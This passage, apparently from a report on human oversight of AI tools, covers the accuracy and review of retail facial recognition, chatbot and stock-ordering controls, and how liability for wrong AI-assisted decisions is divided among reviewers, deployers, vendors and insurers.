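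The order requires training on automation bias. It also bars Rite Aid from using a system without sound scientific evidence that its output is "likely to be accurate". Rite Aid must stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm that the company's changes haven't eliminated. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy rate. If "likely" means more often than not, a system could meet the accuracy condition with four in ten alerts wrong, so the harm condition gives more protection.

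### The Foodstuffs supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, tried facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, had recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it. Its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, mainly because of the trial's safeguards.

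Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it. The lists were for people who had done something seriously harmful, particularly violent offenders, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Two trained employees had to verify each match before anyone acted on it. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner.

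The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat scans of the same person. It raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. Each store averaged about one alert every three days, so employees had plenty of time to look at each one. Rite Aid's figures for the Bronx entry imply that its stores received roughly 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks.

The threshold is better understood as a similarity score than as a probability, although the regulator describes it as the "likelihood of the images matching". If it were a well-calibrated probability, at least 90% of the alerts, or about 1,568, would have been right. Staff confirmed only 69%. Some of the rest may have been correct matches that staff couldn't be sure of, but it would take 360 of them to reach 90%. A shop should therefore not tell its guards that an alert is 90% certain.

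Raising the threshold should have reduced false alerts, but the published totals cover the whole trial, so they don't show by how much. They also can't show how many people on the watchlists walked in without setting off an alert.

### Why an accurate matcher raises false alarms

Staff left 534 of the 1,742 alerts unconfirmed. If all of those were false, the system wrongly flagged only about one scan in 423,000, but about three in ten of its alerts were wrong.

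This happens because people on the watchlist were so rare. Only about one scan in 187,000 led to a confirmed match. Even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces false alerts on a similar scale. Let *p* be the share of scans that show someone on the watchlist, *d* the share of those scans that the system flags, and *f* the share of all other scans that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alerts that are right = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

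The table keeps the trial's false alerts fixed and changes how often people on the watchlist come in. Only the second row describes the real trial.

| Visits by people on the watchlist | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 12,080 | 534 | 96% |
| As in the trial | 1,208 | 534 | 69% |
| One tenth as many | 121 | 534 | 18% |
| None | 0 | 534 | 0% |

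The software is equally accurate in every row. A shop can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figure how many of its own alerts will be right, because that depends on how many offenders return to that shop. If the system keeps offenders away, the share of alerts that are false will rise.

A British case comes close to the bottom row. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group calls the figures "laughable". One false alert in 330,000 scans is close to the New Zealand rate, though a single alert is far too little to estimate a rate from. The lack of any correct alert is a much better argument against the operation than the one false alert.

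An accuracy of 99.9% would be far too low at this scale. A system that wrongly flagged one scan in 1,000 would have given the 25 supermarkets about 226,000 false alerts during the trial, or about 42 per store every day. Only about one alert in 190 would have been correct, and guards would soon have stopped checking the alerts carefully.

Counting scans also understates a shopper's chance of a false alert on each visit. If cameras scanned each visitor 20 times, the trial covered about 11 million visits, and roughly one in 21,000 caused a false alert. That is still rare, but someone who looks like a person on the list could be flagged every time they buy groceries.

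### How many shoppers staff wrongly approached

The reported error rate depends on who counted and when. Soon after the trial, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification in 1,747 alerts and, separately, four cases in which staff established the customer's identity by speaking to them. Consumer NZ, a consumer group, counted all five as mistaken identity. It also noted that staff had spoken to only about half of the people who set off alerts. With both changes, the rate is one in 175 approaches instead of about one in 1,750 alerts. Consumer NZ's denominator is better, because when staff discard an alert, nobody is harmed and no wrongful approach can be found.

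Later press coverage, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that staff approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave. A woman wrongly removed from a Rotorua store took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Nine errors work out to one per 25 million scans, one per 194 alerts, or about one per 97 approaches if staff approached half of those flagged. The rate per approach is closest to the risk that an approach is a mistake, but a shop that wants to sound safe will quote the rate per scan.

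The true number could be higher. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical blog post by Sagen, quotes the full inquiry report, which found up to 13 failures of the checking process. In some cases, fewer than two authorised employees had verified the match, and in others, staff realised afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the stores' notes were too incomplete to show whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both.

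Sagen adds these together and speaks of 117 failures, which is too strong because a missing note doesn't mean that staff accused the wrong person. But she is right that Foodstuffs can't rule it out, and the same weakness left Rite Aid unable to calculate an error rate. Staff may also never record some errors, because a shopper who leaves quietly when asked gives them no reason to think they made a mistake.

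Even so, the two-person check seems to have worked fairly well. If the 534 unconfirmed alerts were all false and nine more false ones got through, staff stopped about 98% of the false alerts. That is far better than doctors did with the AI-drafted messages, but comparing two photographs is a narrower job than finding a missing diagnosis, and three false alerts in ten are enough to keep staff attentive. The true figure could be considerably lower than 98% because some records are missing, and Foodstuffs didn't plant false matches to test its staff.

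Having two people check a match also gives less than twice the protection of having one. If each would accept one false match in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in 100. But they look at the same two pictures, so a good likeness will fool both. The second person should at least decide before hearing the first one's decision.

### Benefits and remaining doubts

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harm in the stores by 16%, or around 100 assaults, threats and similar events (Foodstuffs North Island, *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, 2024). Scarlatti's director says in BusinessDesk's *Foodstuffs’ facial recognition trial reduces harm incidents by 16%* that about half of the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders before they could do more harm.

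If this estimate is right, the trial prevented about eleven serious incidents for each known wrongful approach, and many people would accept that trade. But the estimate is fairly shaky. Foodstuffs paid for the evaluation, and Sagen reports that the planned comparison with other stores suffered because those stores lost interest and sent less data.

The evaluator also had no direct measure of how often guards approach the wrong person without any software. Sagen quotes its best judgement from the inquiry, which was that the technology probably makes false approaches more likely because staff approach more people.

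It is also unclear whom the errors affect most. The software came from overseas, and its developers hadn't trained it on New Zealand's population, so the Office of the Privacy Commissioner can't be sure that it works equally well for Māori and Pacific people. The Office therefore treats human checks as essential. It also expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects the accuracy of matches and staff's responses to them. Human checks are a poor substitute for this monitoring because the checkers may share the software's bias.

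The separate South Island co-operative has since cited the North Island results to support its own trial, describing the setting as comparable, according to Biometric Update. Running a new trial is the right response to results from another co-operative's shops, provided that wrongful approaches are counted properly this time.

Checking that a face matches the watchlist doesn't help if the person shouldn't be on it. In Britain, a company called Facewatch sends retailers more than 500,000 alerts a year, and the retailers' staff decide what to do under their own policies, one of its directors told Biometric Update. A former security guard claims to know of 10 to 15 cases in which shop staff maliciously added someone to the watchlist. The director says the system has strict rules and safeguards against misuse. If the guard is right, a shop could throw out an innocent customer even when the software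 matches the face correctly and two employees confirm the match. Someone other than the employee who adds a person should therefore review the evidence for each new entry. A new entry, unlike an alert, can usually wait an hour for this review.

### Customer service

A shop would lose most of the speed that made its chatbot attractive if someone had to approve every reply, but it can decide in advance what the chatbot may do alone. Wrong opening hours waste a customer's trip, so staff can just check a sample of those answers afterwards. A wrong answer about nuts in a cake could kill someone, so the chatbot should show the product's label or pass the question to a person. The payment system can approve small refunds automatically and hold larger ones for a person to review.

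Limits on discounts, like an insurer's payment limits, belong in the software around the chatbot, because some customers will try to talk the chatbot into a discount. A minimum price in the checkout system will block a discount that is too large even if the chatbot has already agreed to it, though the shop may still be held responsible for the promise.

The chatbot also needs rules for handing a conversation to a person. Sensible triggers include a request for a human, a complaint about safety, an amount above the limit, and a customer who asks the same thing twice. The repeated question is useful because it doesn't depend on the chatbot detecting its own error. A review threshold can catch some other doubtful cases if the shop has tested the confidence signal.

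The share of conversations that a chatbot finishes without involving staff can overstate how well it works, because it counts customers who give up in frustration as successes. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 conversations a day and 700 end without involving staff. Reviewers read a random 100 of the 700, contacting customers where necessary, and find that 15 got a wrong answer and 10 gave up. This suggests the chatbot helped about 525 people, with a plausible range of roughly 460 to 580. If the reviewers do this on the same day, the shop can still ring the customers in the sample who got wrong answers, but not those outside it.

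The retailer should also sample the 300 conversations that were handed to staff. If staff just repeated the chatbot's answer in half of them, the handover rules are probably sending staff too many conversations. If customers had already spent ten minutes with the chatbot without making progress, the handover came too late.

### When overriding a stock order loses money

A manager has time to review every stock order and may know about things that the software has no data on, such as a street festival next weekend. But a manager who is free to change any order can easily make a good one worse, because the best order often looks wrong.

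In another invented example, a shop sells sandwiches that keep for one day. Each one it sells earns $1, and each one it throws away costs $2. On an ordinary day, demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 140. The shop should order the quantity for which

chance that the order covers demand = profit per sale / (profit per sale + cost per unsold item)

Here that is 1/3, which gives an order of 100. At that level, one more sandwich has a two in three chance of earning $1 and a one in three chance of losing $2, so the expected gain is zero.

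The shelf will then be empty before closing time on two days out of three. A manager who keeps seeing an empty shelf and hearing complaints from customers may well raise the order to 120. The shelf then runs out on only one day in three, but profit falls. On a festival day, though, demand might be anywhere between 120 and 180, and a manager who knows this can do much better than the software. The table shows how much each order loses on average, compared with guessing demand exactly.

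| Day | Software's order | Average loss | Manager's order | Average loss | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | $20 | 120 | $30 | Loses $10 |
| Festival | 100 | $50 | 140 | $20 | Gains $30 |

If the manager overrides the software on more than three ordinary days for every festival, the shop would earn more by banning all overrides. It would do better still by allowing them only for reasons the software can't know about. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks where the AI was already better than people.

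The manager could also be right about ordinary days. If customers who find an empty shelf do all their shopping elsewhere, a missed sale might cost the shop $4 instead of $1. The best order would then be 120, which is what the manager chose. The software would have the wrong cost for a missed sale, and the shop should correct that figure instead of relying on someone to override the order every morning.

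Sales records alone can't show which of these is true. If a manager cuts an order to 80 and the shop sells all 80, nobody knows how many more it could have sold. The shop can find out by having managers propose changes as usual, with a reason for each, but carrying out only a random half of them and letting the software's order stand for the rest. After a few months, it can compare profits, including waste, with and without the changes for each kind of reason. If changes for local events make money and changes because "the shelf looked empty" lose it, the shop can keep the first kind and stop the second.

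An experiment like this is easy to justify because the worst result is some wasted bread. No shop could justify the same test with facial recognition, since it would mean randomly ignoring guards who said the software had picked out the wrong person. Instead, the shop has to measure how well guards review matches by planting false ones, and ensure that nobody is approached because of them.

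## Who answers for a wrong decision

When a guard throws an innocent shopper out of a supermarket because of a facial recognition alert, asking who is responsible can mean asking whose job it was to decide, who is professionally answerable, who pays compensation, or who has to fix the cause. The answers may differ. In this case, the guard decided, the supermarket will probably pay, and only the vendor can correct the software.

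People who are professionally answerable must justify their work to an employer or a licensing board. A doctor can face discipline for careless work that harmed nobody, and a company can owe compensation even if none of its staff did anything shameful.

### Assigning responsibility before launch

An organisation can settle much of this before it uses an uncertain tool, by giving four roles to named people:

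| Role | What this person decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the use case | What the tool may do, for which cases, and how much review it gets | A budget for testing and review |
| Approver of the evidence | Whether the test results justify the next step | No bonus or target that depends on the launch |
| Reviewer | Whether to accept the output in a particular case | The underlying evidence, enough time and the authority to disagree |
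| Person who can stop use | Whether to suspend the tool | Power to act without the owner's consent, and staff to take over the work |

In the invented example, the home insurer makes its head of water-damage claims the owner and asks a statistician from another department to approve the evidence. Adjusters are the reviewers, and the manager on duty can switch the tool off. A small company won't have four people for these roles, so it can combine some of them. But whoever is named owner shouldn't also approve the evidence, because that person usually gains most from a launch.

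Some decisions to stop an AI tool can be automatic. In Utah's pilots where an AI system starts new treatments, a severe adverse event triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Rules like this spare managers from making an unpopular decision under pressure. But they only cover events that somebody anticipated, so a person still needs the power to stop the tool for other reasons.

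### One error traced from vendor to reviewer

Suppose the invented insurer now accepts its tool's high-confidence recommendations, and adjusters review the rest. The vendor releases a new version that overlooks a policy clause covering water from a neighbour's home. A family in an apartment makes a valid claim under that clause. The tool recommends "investigate further" with 85% confidence, so the claim goes to an adjuster. She has 90 claims to review in six hours, or four minutes each, and she agrees with the tool. The family waits five weeks for the money, and damp ruins a bedroom floor.

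| Who | What they did | What they should do now |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Released the version without testing it on apartment claims | Correct it and warn other customers |
| Owner | Installed it without a new silent trial | Return to the old version or to full review |
| Approver | Never saw it, because the insurer asked for approval only at launch | Require approval of every new version |
| Reviewer | Agreed without opening the policy | Read the policy, and report when there is no time to |
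| Person who can stop use | Noticed nothing, because nobody counted delays by type of home | Get those counts every week |

Deciding was the adjuster's job, and she has to answer to her employer for not opening the policy. The insurer owes the family compensation regardless of its contract with the vendor. The vendor and the owner have to fix the cause.

If the insurer only disciplines the adjuster, it will miss most of the damage. Suppose the new version has handled 1,000 claims and wrongly held back 20. Disciplining an adjuster for one of those claims won't help the other 19 families. Somebody has to find their claims, which is possible only if the insurer recorded which version handled each one.

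This internal assignment sets out what staff have to do, but it doesn't bind a court, which will apply local law.

### Negligence by clinicians and hospitals

In the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Whether there was a breach depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the US, a lay jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

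A wrong AI output doesn't settle whether the doctor was negligent. A radiologist who studies a scan carefully and misses a barely visible bleed that the tool also missed may have met the standard of care. One who signs the report without opening the scan probably hasn't, however good the tool is. But if the patient would have suffered the same injury even with a correct diagnosis, the claim should fail for lack of causation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that opaque software makes causation harder to prove, because nobody may be able to show why the software went wrong.

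A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American doctors are independent contractors. It can also be liable for its own failures. In Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals owe patients reasonable care over their equipment and must adopt and enforce adequate rules. A patient could plausibly cite this ruling against a hospital that launched an untested sepsis tool or gave its reviewers three minutes per case. Other states have their own versions of the rule, and it isn't clear how far courts will extend them to AI.

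*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* reports that there are few cases in which courts have held organisations liable for the language models they deploy or maintain, partly because many models come with disclaimers or tell users to consult a professional. The physician generally keeps responsibility for the final decision.

### A company's chatbot and the autonomy defence

Outside medicine, a company may have no professional to hold responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

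In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

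The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning would also apply to a shop whose chatbot promises a refund. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so a correct policy elsewhere on the site may not help the shop much.

In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that someone else was at fault. For example, a vendor sued over a missed diagnosis could still argue that the doctor who reviewed the output was at fault.

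### European rules on defective products and oversight

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will make it harder for vendors to shift blame in this way. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

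If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the injured person for the full amount. A vendor therefore can't reduce a patient's compensation by showing that a doctor should have caught the error, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. The vendor also can't use contract terms to escape liability to the patient.

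The directive has limits that matter for the tools described here:

- It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so many tools already in use will stay under the old rules.
- A wrong output doesn't prove a defect. The product must be less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a skin cancer tool to catch every cancer.
- It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A customer with a wrong refund would have to rely on other law, and so would most shoppers whom a guard wrongly accuses.
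- An organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can itself count as the manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a tool on its own should get legal advice first.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't provide compensation for victims. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. Article 26 doesn't mention reviewers' time, but it would be hard to argue that someone with 20 seconds per case has the necessary support.

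A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including remote facial recognition and the pricing of health insurance, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Home insurance claims and stock orders aren't on the list. For remote facial recognition, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, much like the check in the New Zealand supermarkets.

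According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation stays accountable for a decision under EU data protection law even if a reviewer approved it. The paper treats oversight under Article 14 as a safety control, which doesn't transfer the organisation's responsibility to the reviewer. No court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work, so this reading is untested.

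### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagrees

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used mock jurors to find out how an AI's opinion might affect a verdict. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, a team led from Brown University gave more than 1,300 adults a written case about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. For 652 of them, it was a bleed in the brain, and for 682 it was cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

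| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In the brain-bleed case, participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the bleed than if there was no AI. If the AI had also missed the bleed, it made no significant difference unless participants learned how rarely the AI was wrong.

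Fear of being sued discourages reviewers from correcting the tool, which is what hospitals employ them to do. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and half of the flags are false. A radiologist who confirms all 100 sends 50 healthy patients for further tests, but faces little risk of a lawsuit over a missed bleed. A radiologist who dismisses 50 flags and is right about 48 of them spares 48 patients those tests. The other two patients could sue, and their lawyers would show the jury that the AI had been right. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with the AI is too risky, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

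Publishing the tool's error rate can help defend a radiologist who disagreed with it. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people may otherwise assume AI gets everything right. A hospital that measures its tool's errors locally could use this evidence to defend a radiologist who disagreed in good faith. The same figures could count against the hospital if it kept using a tool it knew to be poor.

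In the team's next experiment, published in March 2026, all 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

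Reading every scan twice would protect radiologists more than it protected this patient, who suffered the same brain damage in both versions. It would also lose much of the time the AI could save.

Tacconelli and colleagues also found that people in the US and Germany judged a doctor's decision more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated how reasonable the doctor's choice had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. American laypeople rated the choice of the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. They rated the choice of the unusual dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's agreement therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose.

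The pressure to agree depended on the advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in both countries considered accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. When it recommended standard care, they rated the doctor lower for rejecting the advice. The 248 German physicians in the study reacted much as laypeople did. A reviewer who departs from both the tool and normal practice should therefore record the reason especially carefully.

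None of these participants heard witnesses or debated a verdict with other jurors, and real juries might behave differently. Even without knowing how a jury would decide, some doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about how they would defend themselves if they had disagreed with an AI recommendation. One psychiatrist expected to be at fault after trusting the AI, too.

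### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the reputation of the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains her argument that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. A nurse who has to check a chatbot's advice could be blamed in the same way for overlooking a dangerous prescription. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that doctors could become legally liable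 for errors they have limited control over.

This is unfair to the reviewer and dangerous for future patients. A hospital that can close the case by disciplining a nurse has less reason to ask why the chatbot recommended the drug or how many other patients received the same advice.

The main reply is that somebody has to take the review seriously, and people are more careful when they answer for the result. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, Nolan (2026) reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, argues that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions". Lijo's model of when checking is worthwhile supports this, because reviewers have less reason to look for errors that mostly harm someone else.

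This reply is convincing only if the reviewer can do something about the error. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, philosophers commonly hold someone morally responsible only if the person had control over the action and understood enough about it and its likely consequences. Loss of control through recklessness, or ignorance through negligence, is no excuse. The invented adjuster would meet both conditions if she had 15 minutes and the relevant clause was on her screen. If she had four minutes per claim and a manager who counted only closed files, most of the blame would belong to the people who set her workload. Threatening her with punishment wouldn't give her more time, and might teach her to refer every claim to somebody else.

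Organisations also can't assume that people will shift blame to the vendor when a reviewer has little choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a support system limited people overseeing an AI to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants assigned no more responsibility to the AI or its developer when they had fewer options. Faas and colleagues recommend designing oversight to give reviewers the knowledge and control that real responsibility requires.

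In a fair arrangement, reviewers answer for what they control, such as opening the evidence, giving an honest reason and reporting when they can't keep up. The organisation answers for their workload, the information on their screens and the choice of tool. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* argues that software developers also owe patients a duty of care, because they build these systems to influence treatment. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

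### Contracts between vendors and deployers

The vendor and deployer can agree in advance how to divide the cost of a wrong decision, whatever a court decides about the patient or customer. Many vendors use these agreements to limit their losses. Rite Aid's first facial recognition vendor disclaimed all responsibility for false matches, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees.

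A cap can leave the deployer with most of the cost. In the invented example, suppose the insurer pays $60,000 a year for its tool, and a faulty version wrongly delays 200 claims before anyone notices. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 per delay, the harm comes to $200,000. If the insurer compensates every family in full, it can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $140,000 itself.

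A deployer can ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. The vendor might indemnify a hospital against defects in the software, and the hospital might indemnify the vendor against misuse by its staff. In many cases the tool will have made an error and a reviewer will have missed it, so each side could claim that the other has to pay. The contract should state who pays in those cases. The vendor's indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can afford, which may be little if it is a young company with many injured patients to compensate.

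Hospitals should look especially closely at any contract clause that requires a professional to verify every output. A hospital can comply while doctors review every case, but if it later moves to sampled review, it will breach the contract, and the vendor will have a strong argument for paying nothing. The owner of the use case should therefore reread the contract before each reduction in review.

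Contracts also determine whether a deployer can find and fix the cause of an error. The hypothetical insurer needs notice before each new version is released, the vendor's own test results, the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and help tracing affected claims. When a tool's reliability is unproven, these rights may be worth more than a higher liability cap because they can prevent some losses.

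### Insurance that excludes or covers AI errors

A business's ordinary liability insurance may not pay if an AI tool harms someone, though many businesses assume it will. Optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, took effect in January 2026 and lets an insurer exclude harm arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

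Which AI systems lose insurance cover depends on how the exclusion is worded. An exclusion for generative AI could leave a shop without cover for a chatbot's dangerous advice about allergies, while a facial recognition system or sepsis score might remain covered because neither generates text or images. A broad exclusion could affect all three. A hospital also has to check its malpractice policy, because general liability policies usually don't cover professional errors. Whoever approves the evidence for a new tool should ask the insurer about cover in writing before the launch.

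Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy can pay out if a tool's accuracy falls well below its initial level, but it may pay nothing for an error by a tool that is still performing as expected.

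Such policies give organisations another reason to test a tool before launch, because without an initial figure, nobody can show that its accuracy has fallen. However, they are a poor substitute for review, because some wrong decisions cause harm that a payment can't undo, such as a stroke.

### Liability in Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's agreement for AI prescription renewals addresses most of these questions, though its answers don't fit together well. The state set aside some of its licensing rules for Doctronic but left patients free to sue. Under the signed contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Doctronic also agreed to hold the policy office and the state's licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot, so the officials who approved the system have little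 financial stake in its mistakes.

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor. The state presents this as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order, and says the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But under the contract, the licensing division won't take action for unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

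The exception is reasonable because a doctor who never saw a request could hardly have prevented the error, and disciplining that doctor would create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes. But once the system starts renewing prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them, a patient may learn very little from the name on the label about who made the decision. The patient could still sue the doctor, who might reply that the system had decided.

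The state says that companies in its pilots must either self-insure or carry malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI errors, and that their agreements forbid them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Neither requirement appears in the general terms or safety plan of the contract that Doctronic signed in October 2025, or in the state's list of later changes. The office may have imposed them separately, since the contract requires Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes.

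According to Nolan, Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI and holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a law firm commentary on JD Supra, suggests that this cover may influence how future regulators and courts assign responsibility. The policy's value to a patient depends on how much it pays and whether it covers a renewal that no doctor reviewed. Self-insurance would be weaker protection, because a start-up that pays claims from its own funds might run out of money after a few serious injuries. The contract requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but doesn't specify an amount.

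Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, takes the shortage of doctors seriously and thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis. According to Stanford Law School's summary of her article, she also questions who would be accountable for errors, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Her criticism dates from March 2026, and Doctronic may have changed its terms since. A court might not enforce a disclaimer, particularly as the contract preserves patients' legal remedies, but it could still discourage an injured patient from calling a lawyer. Before letting the system renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, Utah could remove much of the doubt by writing the ban on disclaimers and minimum insurance into the contract itself.
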